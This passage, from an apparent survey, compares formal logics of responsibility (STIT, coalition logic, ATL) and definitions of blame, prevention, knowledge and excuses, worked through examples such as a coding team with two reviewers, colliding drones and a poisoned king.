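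An example in Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) unintentionally shows that someone can be able to prevent an outcome without deserving blame for it. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. In the model, the vehicles collide if the uncle brakes, whatever the lorry driver does, and do not collide if he drives on. The uncle could therefore have prevented the collision, and the lorry driver could not. The uncle also saw to the collision by braking, so the seeing-to-it test gives the same result. Yet few people would blame a man for being hit from behind while obeying a traffic light. The model leaves out traffic rules and any earlier moment at which the lorry driver could have kept a longer distance.

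### The principles of blame

Naumov and Tao give eight axioms and prove that they are sound and complete, which means that the axioms yield all the formulas that are true on every play of every such game, and no others. Some are standard principles about what is true on every play. The rest are about blame:

- Truth: a coalition is blamable only for what is true.
- None to Blame: the empty coalition is never blamable.
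- Monotonicity: if $C$ is blamable for $\varphi$, so is every larger coalition that includes $C$.
- Fairness: if $C$ is blamable for $\varphi$ on one play, it is blamable for $\varphi$ on every play where $\varphi$ is true.
- Blame for Cause: if $\varphi$ always brings $\psi$ with it and $C$ is blamable for $\psi$, then $C$ is also blamable for $\varphi$, provided $\varphi$ is true.
- Joint Responsibility: suppose $C$ and $D$ have no members in common, $C$ is blamable for $\varphi$ on some play, and $D$ is blamable for $\psi$ on some play. If "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is true on the actual play, then $C$ and $D$ together are blamable for "$\varphi$ or $\psi$".

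Naumov and Tao note that Joint Responsibility is superadditivity applied to prevention. Under Rule 2, either approval is enough. R could have prevented "R approves", and H could have prevented "H approves". When the change is risky, harm follows exactly when R approves or H approves, so by Joint Responsibility the pair is blamable for the harm.

Fairness makes blame independent of what $C$ actually did. The justification is that if $\varphi$ is true, $C$ cannot have taken the action that would have ruled $\varphi$ out, so $C$ must have passed up its chance. This is convincing for individuals but less so for groups. For example, if R approves a risky change under Rule 2 and H blocks it, harm follows and the pair is blamable, although H did everything H could.

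Monotonicity is also controversial. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019), which adds the sacrifice needed to prevent an outcome to this logic, acknowledges that one may question blaming a larger coalition for what a part of it did. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), which also requires that the coalition knew how to prevent the outcome, defends the axiom by appeal to ordinary usage. Newspapers blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it. This usage seems acceptable in a headline, but an investigator usually wants to find the smallest group that could have prevented the harm.

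A more troublesome consequence of Blame for Cause is that verdicts depend on how one describes the outcome. Under Rule 2, H could not have prevented the harm alone, because R might have approved. But H could have prevented "harm after two approvals" by blocking, whatever R did. H is therefore blamable for "harm after two approvals", which also occurred, but not for the harm itself. By contrast, an agent who sees to an outcome under a specific description also sees to it under any vaguer one, unless the outcome so described was inevitable. Anyone who uses the prevention test should therefore settle the wording of the harm before examining who did what.

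### The reviewers under the two rules

Applying guaranteed prevention to the coding team at the moment of review gives the following verdicts, shown beside those for seeing-to-it.

| Coalition | Rule 1: saw to the harm | Rule 1: could have guaranteed prevention | Rule 2: saw to the harm | Rule 2: could have guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | no | no | no | no |
| R | no | yes | yes | no |
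| H | no | yes | yes | no |
| R and H | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under each rule, the two tests give opposite results for a reviewer acting alone, because a single block decides the outcome under Rule 1 and a single approval decides it under Rule 2.

*Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) shows the same reversal with an example from Joseph Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies could have prevented the deaths and neither saw to them. If it takes 50 kilograms, both saw to the deaths and neither could have prevented them. If it takes 80, company A meets both conditions and company B meets neither.

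The tests agree in the 80-kilogram case because company A's choice alone determines the outcome. Disagreement between them is a sign of shared control, and neither test is then enough on its own. If a company running Rule 2 recorded only whether each reviewer could have prevented the harm, both reviewers would look uninvolved. Under Rule 1, a record of only who saw to the harm would omit that either reviewer could have stopped it.

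### Defining one form of responsibility by the other

In the same article, Naumov and Tao prove that guaranteed prevention, which they call counterfactual responsibility, is definable from seeing-to-it. Write $\mathsf{ST}_a\varphi$ for "agent $a$ sees to it that $\varphi$", in the deliberative sense, and $\mathsf{CF}_a\varphi$ for "$a$ is counterfactually responsible for $\varphi$". Then

$$\mathsf{CF}_a\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \varphi \wedge \mathsf{ST}_a\neg\mathsf{ST}_a\neg\varphi$$

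In words, $\varphi$ is true and $a$ saw to it that $a$ did not see to it that $\varphi$ is false. The idea goes back to the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who held that people forbear from an action when they can do it but do not.

The formula is true of H under Rule 1. H approved the change, and an approval cannot guarantee that no harm follows, so H's choice guaranteed that H did not see to the absence of harm. The deliberative operator also requires a play on which H *does* see to the absence of harm. There is one, because H could have blocked the change. Under Rule 2 the formula is false, because a block by H guarantees nothing about the harm and so there is no such play.

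Naumov and Tao prove that the reverse definition is impossible by constructing two games for a single agent, Alice, who has three actions. In both games, action $a$ makes $p$ certain and action $c$ leaves $p$ to chance. Action $b$ works like $a$ in the first game and like $c$ in the second. Suppose Alice chooses $b$ and $p$ turns out to be true. She saw to $p$ in the first game but not in the second. Yet every formula built from counterfactual responsibility and Alice's prior knowledge has the same truth value in both cases, because such formulas depend on which kinds of action she had, not on which kind she chose, and she had the same two kinds in both games.

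So an investigator who knows exactly who could have prevented what may still be unable to determine who saw to the harm, but one who knows who saw to what, both in the actual play and in every other possible play, can determine who could have prevented it. This asymmetry is specific to one-step games. Shi shows that when agents move in turn, and seeing-to-it is defined to suit that setting, neither form is definable from the other.

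### Two drones on a collision course

Suppose drone A flies east and drone B flies west along the same line. At the same moment, each must swerve north or south, and they collide if they choose the same direction. Both swerve north and collide.

As in the coin game, each drone could have avoided the bad outcome given the other's move, but neither could have guaranteed avoiding it. Neither drone alone saw to the collision, because the other might have chosen the opposite side. The pair passes the tests of seeing-to-it and guaranteed prevention, but no individual drone passes either test, so those two tests leave a responsibility gap.

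Coalition logic by itself cannot express prevention with others fixed, because $[C]$ carries no information about what the others actually did. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao discuss a STIT formula for it from Lorini and Schwarzentruber, $\varphi \wedge \neg[Ag \setminus C]\varphi$, where $Ag$ is the set of all agents. They take it to mean that $\varphi$ is true and the agents outside $C$ had no *strategy* to force it. This reading treats the STIT brackets as a statement of ability, which can change the verdict. Suppose that, under Rule 2, R blocks a risky change and H approves it. R did not guarantee the harm, so on the STIT reading H could have prevented it, which is correct. But R *could* have forced the harm by approving, so on the ability reading the formula is false of H, even though H cast the only vote for the change.

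Naumov and Tao, Jiang and Naumov, Shi, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues all use guaranteed prevention. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes guaranteed prevention as the way recent work in AI has interpreted "could have done otherwise". Parker and colleagues and De Giacomo and colleagues follow Lorini, Longin and Mayor in holding the other agents' behavior fixed. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) does the same and includes a two-agent table with the same pattern as the drones. Baier and colleagues define both versions, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) presents their version with the others fixed as responsibility in the sense of cause. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a third condition, which is that the agent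 belonged to a coalition that guaranteed the outcome and could not have guaranteed it without that agent.

### What each test is good for

Guaranteed prevention is the better test of whether a role gave someone real control. If a company wants to hold H answerable for stopping risky changes, H should be able to stop them without relying on R, as under Rule 1. But the test is a poor guide to what made the difference in a particular case. In the split vote under Rule 2, only H approved, and the harm would not have happened without that approval, but H could not have guaranteed prevention.

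Prevention with others fixed handles the split vote correctly, but it is a poor basis for criticism because it relies on hindsight, and drone A had no reason to prefer south.

De Giacomo and colleagues call an agent's responsibility "inexcusable" if the agent had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome in the actual case and is never worse than the agent's own choice. This test is between the other two in strength. Anyone who could have guaranteed prevention had such an alternative, and anyone who had such an alternative passes the test that holds the others' choices fixed. H has no excuse in the split vote, since blocking a risky change is never worse than approving it and is sometimes better. Both drones have an excuse, because going south would have been worse if the other drone had gone south. These verdicts seem right, and this may be the best of the three tests for judging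 a single simultaneous decision.

Holding the other agents' choices fixed can also help an agent choose in advance. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent picks a plan under which it could never be responsible in this sense for a harm, the harm does not occur unless it was unavoidable. Under Rule 2, a reviewer who approves a risky change might be the only one who did, and would then be responsible for any harm. A reviewer who blocks it cannot be responsible, because if harm follows anyway, changing that vote would not have prevented it. If both reviewers reason this way, both block the change and no harm follows, even though they never communicate and neither could have guaranteed this alone.

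The theorem does not help the drones, since either side might be the wrong one. They need a convention, such as the aviation rule that aircraft meeting head-on both turn right. Under that rule, A would have gone south and B north. If both go north, A has broken the rule and B has followed it, but the tests still give the same result for both drones, because the rule does not change what either of them could have done.

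## ATL and prevention over time under limited knowledge

Teams usually act over many steps, and the chance to prevent a harm can pass from one member to another. C could have prevented the harm by writing a safe change, but a one-step analysis of the vote does not show this, because at that point C could only wait. ATL covers such cases because its strategies can run for any number of steps.

### Strategies over time

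Alur and colleagues build ATL formulas from basic propositions, "not", "or", and three kinds of statement about what a coalition $A$ can ensure:

- $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle \bigcirc\varphi$: $A$ has a joint strategy that makes $\varphi$ true in the next state.
- $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle \Box\varphi$: $A$ has a joint strategy that keeps $\varphi$ true now and in every later state.
- $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle \varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$: $A$ has a joint strategy that makes $\psi$ true sooner or later and keeps $\varphi$ true until then.

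The strategy has to work whatever the agents outside $A$ do. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Diamond\varphi$, read "$A$ can eventually bring about $\varphi$", is short for $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\,\text{true}\;\mathcal{U}\,\varphi$. Here $\Box$ and $\Diamond$ mean "always" and "eventually", whereas in STIT they mean "settled" and "possible".

Write $\mathrm{out}(q, F_A)$ for the set of infinite sequences of states that can follow from $q$ when the members of $A$ use the strategies $F_A$. The truth condition for "always" is then

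$$q \models \langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\varphi \iff \text{for some } F_A,\ \varphi \text{ holds at every state of every sequence in } \mathrm{out}(q, F_A)$$

Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game. In each round a protagonist picks actions for everyone in $A$, and then an antagonist picks actions for everyone else. The formula is true if the protagonist has a winning strategy.

One of their models is a railway crossing with two players, a train and a gate controller. The train can ask to enter, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. A train with permission can enter or give it up. While the train is outside without permission, $\langle\langle \text{controller}\rangle\rangle\Box\,\text{outside}$ is true, because the controller can refuse every request. The train can get in only if the controller cooperates. Once the controller has granted permission, $\langle\langle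 \text{train}\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\,\text{inside}$ becomes true and the controller can no longer keep the train out.

The "next" form is the same as $[A]\varphi$ in coalition logic. Nesting $[A]$ covers any fixed number of steps, so $[H][H]\neg\text{harm}$ would be enough for the two steps of the coding example. But if a reviewer has to prevent harm for as long as the team operates, the formula needs $\Box$.

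### Who could still prevent the harm

The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm}$ means that $A$ can keep the harm from ever happening. Alur and colleagues use a formula of this form to express that a controller can keep a system within its safe states. For each state of the actual history, the table gives the minimal groups $A$ for which $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\neg\text{harm}$ is true, assuming for now that everyone can recognise a risky change.

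| State on the history | Rule 1 (both must approve) | Rule 2 (either approval suffices) |
|---|---|---|
| start | C alone; R alone; H alone | C alone; R and H together |
| risky change awaiting review | R alone; H alone | R and H together |
| harm | no group | no group |

C could prevent the harm only at the start. The reviewers could prevent it at the start, by planning to block the change, and also when the change reached them. No coalition satisfies the formula once the harm has happened, because "always" includes the present.

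An ATL formula describes only what can happen from a given state onwards, so finding out who could have prevented the harm requires evaluating the formula at each earlier state of the history.

### From ability to responsibility

Yazdanpanah and colleagues define backward responsibility in this way. A coalition is backward responsible for a harm, given a history that ends in it, if

- at some earlier state on the history, the coalition had a uniform strategy that would have avoided the harm from then on, whatever the others did, and
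- the coalition is minimal, meaning that no smaller coalition inside it meets that condition.

A coalition is *forward* responsible at a state if it has such a strategy from that state and is minimal. The paper proves that a coalition is backward responsible for a harm exactly when it was forward responsible at one of the states in the history. A designer can therefore compute before launch the states at which each coalition is forward responsible, and after an incident an investigator only has to look up the states the team went through. In the coding team, the definition makes C, R and H each responsible individually under Rule 1. Under Rule 2, it makes C responsible alone and the two reviewers responsible as a pair.

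The theorem holds only on one reading of "minimal". Suppose that, under Rule 2, H alone could have prevented the harm by cancelling the release before the vote, and that R and H form a minimal group at the vote. Read literally, the definition of backward responsibility excludes the pair, because a smaller coalition inside it could have prevented the harm at another point in the history. The theorem includes the pair, because forward responsibility compares coalitions at a single state, as does the ATL version of the definition later in Yazdanpanah and colleagues' article. The literal reading seems better for assigning blame, since it doesn't blame R for something H could have stopped alone, but the other reading is easier to compute from a table of states.

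The result also depends on where the history starts. If the investigator's model starts with the review, the result excludes C. The definition doesn't rank early chances to stop the harm against late ones, although many people would be harsher on whoever had the last clear chance.

### The poisoned king

Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate the definition with four community leaders, N, E, W and S, who visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of theriacal, an antidote. Four grams of either substance kill, and a gram of one neutralises a gram of the other. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S. Nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, leaving 4 grams of antidote unneutralised, and the king dies.

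None of the leaders could have guaranteed the king's survival alone. Four minimal groups could have done so:

| Group | What its members should have done | What could be left in the wine |
|---|---|---|
| N and S | both keep their pills | at most 3 grams of either substance |
| E and S | both keep their pills | at most 3 grams of antidote or 1 gram of poison |
| W and S | W drops his pill, S keeps his | at most 3 grams of antidote or 1 gram of poison |
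| N, E and W | E drops his pill, N and W keep theirs | 3 grams of poison or 2 grams of antidote |

Once N and E had both dropped their pills, the wine contained a fatal 4 grams of poison, and only W and S could still save the king. The other three groups are responsible because of what they could have done at the start. N, W and S could also have saved him, but they are not a minimal group because W and S didn't need N. Yazdanpanah and colleagues then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to give each leader an individual share of the responsibility.

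They attribute the exclusion of N and W to a lack of knowledge, because these two could save the king only if they knew that E would drop his pill. But knowledge would not have given N and W enough power, because if E keeps his pill, S can kill the king with 5 grams of antidote whatever they do. The list of minimal groups would be the same even if W and S could see exactly what was in the wine. The example shows well how timing and group size matter, but not what difference knowledge makes.

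### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

To represent limited knowledge, Yazdanpanah and colleagues add a relation for each agent to the concurrent game structure, where $q \sim_a q'$ means that agent $a$ cannot tell state $q$ from state $q'$. An agent must have the same actions available in both states, since otherwise the list of options would reveal which state it was in. A strategy $\zeta_a$ is uniform if

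$$q \sim_a q' \;\Rightarrow\; \zeta_a(q) = \zeta_a(q')$$

Their strategies are also *memoryless*, so an agent's action depends only on the current state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) treats uniform memoryless strategies as standard and uses them because they match practical model checkers such as MCMAS. This restriction can affect verdicts. Suppose H reads a change in one step and votes in the next, on a screen that shows only two buttons. A memoryless H cannot base the vote on what the change contained unless the modeller makes H's memory part of the state.

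Uniformity alone does not ensure that an agent knows what to do. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber standing in front of a safe whose code a banker has set to 23087. A wrong code closes the vault door and traps him. A plan to type whatever the code is is not uniform, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code. But "type 23087" is uniform, and it would work. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which, so in the ordinary sense he cannot open the safe.

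Philosophers distinguish knowing that some strategy works (knowledge *de dicto*) from knowing of a particular strategy that it works (knowledge *de re*). To express *de re* knowledge, Jamroga and Ågotnes evaluate formulas at a set of states instead of one state. An agent has practical knowledge of how to achieve $\varphi$ if a single strategy achieves it from every state that the agent considers possible.

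The definition of Yazdanpanah and colleagues requires only that the uniform strategy work from the actual state on the history. Baier and colleagues argue that it should work from every state the coalition could not tell apart from the actual one. An example from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* shows why this matters. Alice holds a long and a short straw with the lengths hidden, and Bob picks one. If Bob loses by picking the left-hand straw, "pick the right-hand straw" was a uniform strategy that would have won from the actual state. The definition of Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore wrongly makes Bob responsible for losing a fair draw.

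In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao add to their definition of blame the stricter requirement that the coalition's preventive action work from every initial state the coalition could not distinguish from the actual one. In their example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches a junction, and the driver of a car must either speed up or slow down to avoid it, depending on the truck's speed. She doesn't know the speed, slows down, and hits the truck. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, but she didn't know that, so she is not blamable. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio and still slowed down would be blamable.

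Giving an agent more information can therefore make it responsible for more. People usually want this, but it also gives a company a reason to limit what it tells its reviewers. The definition doesn't consider whether an agent could have found out what it didn't know. The car driver had no time to ask about the truck's speed, but a reviewer who never opened the test results had time to do so. To cover the reviewer's case, a modeller has to include opening the results as an earlier action, so that the reviewer has a strategy of looking first and then voting.

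Agents who forget raise a different problem. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* describes an agent who knows that a certain action will leave her confused about where she is, but also that anything she does while confused will bring her to a point where she can recognise how to succeed. Intuitively, she knows how to succeed from the start, but a definition that requires one known good action at every step implies that she doesn't, because while confused she cannot identify an action that works in all the situations she considers possible. An extra clause fixes this by not requiring an agent to know what to do at a point where every available action leads to success. The clause makes no difference for agents who remember everything, but real procedures sometimes require people to forget, as when a judge instructs a jury to ignore certain evidence.

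All these restrictions apply to the team's knowledge, not to that of the judge who assigns responsibility. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume an omniscient judge, who knows the whole history, and suggest two alternatives for future work. A cautious judge would hold a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, whereas a credulous judge would need only one such history. The cautious approach suits a murder inquiry, but a doctor looking for the virus that caused a death may prefer the credulous one.

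### A reviewer who cannot see the risk

Now suppose that R can still tell risky changes from safe ones, but H cannot. H then has only two uniform strategies, approving everything and blocking everything.

For the harm alone, this changes no entry in the earlier table. Under Rule 1, H can prevent the harm by blocking everything, whatever C and R do. This works whether a change is safe or risky, so H also *knows* that it works. H is therefore responsible for the harm even under Naumov and Tao's stricter definition. Under Rule 2, R and H can still prevent the harm together by blocking everything.

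This is a harsh verdict, since a reviewer who blocks everything is useless to the company. The trouble is that the formula mentions only the harm. To require that safe changes also ship, we can divide the "no harm" state into two. One of them, "missed", is reached when the reviewers stop a safe change, and the other covers every good result. The goal is then

$$\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\neg(\text{harm} \vee \text{missed})$$

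In the first team, H is the only approver. If H can recognise risk, H can achieve the goal by approving only safe changes. If H cannot, approving everything lets risky changes through and blocking everything stops safe ones, so from the start H has no uniform strategy for achieving the goal.

When R is back under Rule 1, it cannot achieve the goal alone from the start, because H might block a safe change. But R and H can achieve it together if R blocks only risky changes and H approves everything. The table shows these results and those for the moment when the risky change arrives.

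| Coalition | Has a uniform strategy from the start | Has one that works from the actual risky change | Knows one at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H as only approver, recognises risk | yes | yes | yes |
| H as only approver, cannot recognise risk | no | yes | no |
| H alone under Rule 1, cannot recognise risk | no | yes | no |
| R alone under Rule 1, recognises risk | no | yes | yes |
| R and H under Rule 1, only R recognises risk | yes | yes | yes |

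Yazdanpanah and colleagues require only the middle column, and every row meets that requirement. Even an H who cannot recognise risk counts as responsible, because "block everything" happens to be right for the change that arrived. The same problem arose with the robber's "type 23087". Under Rule 1, the last column leads to a much more sensible verdict: R is individually responsible for the failure because R could have blocked the change and knew that this was right, while H is not because H did not know what to do.

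The two readings of "minimal" now give different results for the pair. On the literal reading, R and H are not a responsible group, because R alone had a known way to avoid the failure once the change arrived. If we compare coalitions state by state, the pair is still responsible because of what the two could have done from the start, even though H's approval was what their joint strategy required.

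A loophole in the formula lets C and H achieve the goal from the start as well, so the formal goal needs as much scrutiny as the model. If C writes only risky changes and H blocks them all, there is never a safe change to miss. The modeller could instead require that a safe change ship, but under Rule 1 all three members would have to cooperate to achieve that.

In the pair's strategy, H approves every change, so H's approval adds nothing to R's judgment. The pair can also succeed under Rule 2, but H must block every change while R approves only the safe ones. Because H cannot recognise risk, R makes every decision in both cases. A company that adds such a reviewer to meet a requirement for human oversight gains no protection unless the reviewer is willing to block everything.

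### What a group knows

For a coalition, one must also decide what counts as group knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes replace the single robber with a gang. If the robbers can talk beforehand, they can pool their knowledge and choose the best plan. If they have to coordinate without communicating, each must identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can identify it, know that the others know this, and so on. They conclude that no single notion of group knowledge fits every case. Sometimes it is enough that an outsider, such as a consulting firm, can find a strategy for the group to carry out.

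Naumov and Tao use pooled knowledge, so a coalition can tell two states apart if any of its members can. This can overstate what a group could have done. Suppose R can inspect changes for risk but has no vote and cannot contact H, who is the only approver and cannot recognise risk. If a risky change ships, the pair counts as blamable for the failure, because between them they "knew" the change was risky and H could have blocked it, even though H never had that information. When an AI reviewer's findings go to a dashboard that nobody reads, a modeller should require each member's action to depend only on what that member knows.

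Coordination can also fail when both reviewers know everything. If R and H can both recognise risk under Rule 1, several joint strategies achieve the goal: R can filter while H approves everything, H can filter while R approves everything, or both can filter. If R follows the plan in which H filters, and H follows the plan in which R filters, both approve a risky change and harm follows, which would produce the two approvals in the log. The $\langle\langle R,H\rangle\rangle$ claim is still true, because ATL requires only that a good joint strategy exists, not that the members have agreed on one.

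### Excuses

The knowledge requirement excuses agents who could not have known how to prevent an outcome. The "inexcusable" responsibility of De Giacomo and colleagues depends instead on whether the agent had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and was never worse than what it chose. They work in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes finite histories using "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" but has no operator for what a coalition can do. A single agent faces an *environment*, which includes the rest of the team. Mu and Najib call this a first-person perspective. The agent assumes only that the environment obeys a formula restricting what it can do, not that it behaves rationally.

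In one example, a robot decides in the morning and again later in the day whether to water a plant, which rain may also water. Suppose the plant needs watering exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, it rains in the evening, and the plant gets too much water. The robot is *passively* responsible for this, because if it had never watered the plant, the rain would have been enough. But it has an excuse, because never watering would have been worse on a dry day.

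De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent risks inexcusable responsibility for an outcome exactly when its strategy is not a *best-effort* strategy for avoiding that outcome. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well against every possible environment and better against some. To avoid all risk of passive responsibility, the agent needs a *dominant* strategy, one that does at least as well as every alternative against every environment, and often none exists. An agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility, however, because a best-effort strategy always exists. For this reason, they consider inexcusable responsibility the most useful of their notions for choosing what to do.

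Assigning responsibility after the fact is harder, because a log shows only part of the environment's strategy. Given a history, De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible against at least one environment strategy that fits that history. Agents are therefore held responsible rather easily. In their model, the environment moves after the agent in each round and can react to its move. If H is the agent under Rule 2 and both reviewers approved, the history fits a strategy in which R would have blocked if H had. H is then responsible for the harm under this model. But in a simultaneous vote, R could not have reacted to H, so H's vote made no difference. Applications of the model to simultaneous decisions should rule out such reactions.

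An H who cannot recognise risk and approves a risky change under Rule 1 has no excuse if only the harm matters, since blocking everything is never worse. H may have an excuse if approving safe changes also matters. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* extends the approach to several values, some of which may take priority over others, and presents responsibility as an exchange between an accuser and an agent. The accuser names an alternative strategy that would have led to a better result, and the agent may reply with a case in which that alternative would have done worse.

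If the accuser objects that H could have blocked every change, H can reply that this would have stopped a safe change. This reply is enough for a *weak excuse*, even if preventing harm has priority over shipping. If H can tell risky changes from safe ones, the accuser can name a better alternative, which is to approve only the safe changes. H has no reply to this, because approving only safe changes is never worse than approving everything. So H is excused only when H cannot tell the changes apart, which seems right.

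An agent has a *strong excuse* only if its choice would have been better in some other case by at least as much as it was worse in the actual one. H has no strong excuse if harm matters more than a missed change. Strong excuses can lead to circular preferences, in which an agent should prefer a first strategy to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* therefore relies mainly on weak excuses, though strong ones may seem fairer. Attributing responsibility in this model still requires knowing every agent's strategy, which is difficult when some agents are human.

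The model is more practical for choosing a strategy in advance. Under it, an agent should choose a strategy that no alternative dominates and that also minimises the agent's worst possible regret. At least one such strategy always exists. If H cannot recognise risk, neither approving everything nor blocking everything dominates the other. The worst regret from approving everything is a harm that H could have stopped, and the worst regret from blocking everything is a safe change that never shipped. If preventing harm has priority, H should block everything. A company that finds this unacceptable should give H a way to recognise risk, or stop relying on H's approval as a safeguard.

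## What each logic can and cannot express

In the ATL analysis of the coding team, the formulas expressed only what each coalition could do at each state, and a definition in ordinary English combined those results with the history. Software can check a verdict in a single step only if someone writes the whole claim as a formula, which not every logic allows. The table compares the three basic logics on six claims about a coalition $G$ and a harm. "STIT" here means STIT with an operator $X$ for "at the next moment" and an agency operator for every group.

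| Claim | Coalition logic | ATL | STIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$'s actual choice guaranteed the harm | no | no | yes |
| $G$ could have prevented it whatever the others did | ability only | ability only | yes |
| $G$ could have prevented it given what the others did | no | no | yes |
| $G$ knew how to prevent it | no | no | no |
| The chance arose several steps earlier | fixed number of steps, ability only | any number of steps, ability only | fixed number of steps |
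| No smaller group qualifies | yes | yes | yes |

The first and third claims depend on what the agents actually did. A formula of coalition logic or ATL is true or false at a state, and "risky change awaiting review" is the same state whichever way R and H are about to vote. A STIT formula is true or false at a moment and a history, so its truth can depend on the votes. At the moment of review, the first three claims are the earlier STIT formulas with $X$ added:

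$$[G]X\,\text{harm} \wedge \neg\Box X\,\text{harm}$$

$$X\,\text{harm} \wedge \Diamond[G]X\neg\text{harm}$$

$$X\,\text{harm} \wedge \neg[Ag \setminus G]X\,\text{harm}$$

"Ability only" in the table means one can write "$G$ can prevent the harm" but cannot add, in the same formula, that the harm occurred.

None of the three logics has an operator for knowledge, and adding one works better in STIT than in ATL. The ATL operator $\langle\langle H\rangle\rangle$ combines two statements, that H has some strategy and that this strategy works whatever the others do. To express the *de re* knowledge that the robber at the safe lacked, the knowledge operator must go between the two, but ATL only allows it in front, which gives only *de dicto* knowledge that some strategy will work. STIT keeps the two parts separate, so one can write $\Diamond K_H[H]X\neg\text{harm}$, provided that what H knows includes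 what H is doing.

To describe earlier chances to prevent harm, coalition logic needs one nested operator per step, while ATL's "always" covers any number of steps. STIT with $X$ also needs one layer per step, but one can add $XX\,\text{harm}$ to state that harm followed two steps later. A past operator removes the need for a layer per step. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini, 2013) includes operators for both past and future. With these, one can write a formula, evaluated at the moment of harm, stating that C once had a choice that guaranteed no harm would ever follow.

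To express that a coalition is minimal, it is enough to state, for each smaller non-empty group within it, that the group does not qualify. This takes two statements for a pair and more than a million for a coalition of twenty.

The STIT column somewhat overstates what STIT can express, because many temporal versions leave out most groups. The language of Boudou and Lorini has agency operators only for individuals, and those of Lorini and of Rong and Ding add only one for the whole team. In a team of more than three, these languages have no direct translation for "these three saw to the harm". They also have none for "H could have prevented it given what the others did", because the others are a group. Troquard and Walther point out in *ATL with contexts* that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of STIT with groups, whether some model makes it true, which may be one reason for leaving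 groups out. An investigator needs to check a formula only on a particular finite model, and this result does not prevent that.

### Translating between the logics

Coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only the "next" operator, a result due to Valentin Goranko. Its $[A]\varphi$ is ATL's $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\varphi$. One of ATL's axioms shows what the larger logic adds:

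$$\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \varphi \wedge \langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\Box\varphi$$

$A$ can keep $\varphi$ true forever exactly when $\varphi$ is true now and $A$ can reach a next state from which it can still keep $\varphi$ true forever. Applying this axiom repeatedly adds "next" operators but never removes the "always", so no single formula of coalition logic can replace the "always" formula in every model.

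Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *From Coalition Logic to STIT*, translate coalition logic into STIT. The main clause is

$$\mathrm{tr}([A]\varphi) = \Diamond[A]X\,\mathrm{tr}(\varphi)$$

or "possibly, $A$ sees to it that next $\varphi$". A basic fact $p$ becomes $\Box p$, because STIT allows facts at one moment to differ between histories and coalition logic does not. The translation requires time to move in discrete steps and the agents' joint choice to determine the next moment. Under those assumptions, a formula is true in some model of coalition logic exactly when its translation is true in some STIT model.

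The translation needs the $X$, and it must come directly after the agency operator. At the start, C can bring it about that a change awaits review, but C cannot then ensure that one still awaits review a step later, which coalition logic writes as $[C](\text{waiting} \wedge \neg[C]\text{waiting})$. If we drop $X$ from the translation, both halves of the formula describe the same moment and it becomes a contradiction, because under the Chellas operator every agent sees to whatever is already settled. If we move $X$ in front of the agency operator, to get $\Diamond X[A]\varphi$, then $A$ counts as able to force any next state that is possible at all. Under Rule 1, H could then force harm even though R has a veto.

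Translating ATL into STIT requires a version of STIT with strategies. *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, uses Horty's operator $\Diamond_s[A]_s\varphi$, read "it is strategically possible that $A$ sees to it that $\varphi$". This formula is true if $A$ has a strategy that guarantees $\varphi$ on every history the strategy allows. The translation of $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\varphi$ is $\Diamond_s[A]_sX\varphi$, and "always" and "until" are handled in the same way. The theorem is again that a formula is satisfiable exactly when its translation is.

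$\Diamond_s[A]_s$ is a single operator, although it looks like two. At any moment, a history belongs to exactly one of an agent's choices, so the history determines what the agent is choosing. But one history can fit several strategies, as H's approval of a risky change does, so a moment and a history don't determine whether H's strategy guarantees something. The embedding expresses ATL's claims about ability in a philosophical theory of agency, but it gives no way to state which strategy an agent carried out.

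Broersen and colleagues consider their assumptions about time and determinism harmless because a modeller can represent chance as an extra agent called "nature". This seems right for reasoning about ability, but nature might then count as responsible for an outcome, as luck might in the shooting case.

Boudou and Lorini connect STIT with coalition logic and ATL by interpreting temporal STIT on concurrent game structures. Their language adds individual agency operators to CTL*, a logic for describing what happens on some or all future paths. An investigator can therefore use one model of the team for all three logics.

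### Why ATL cannot attribute responsibility

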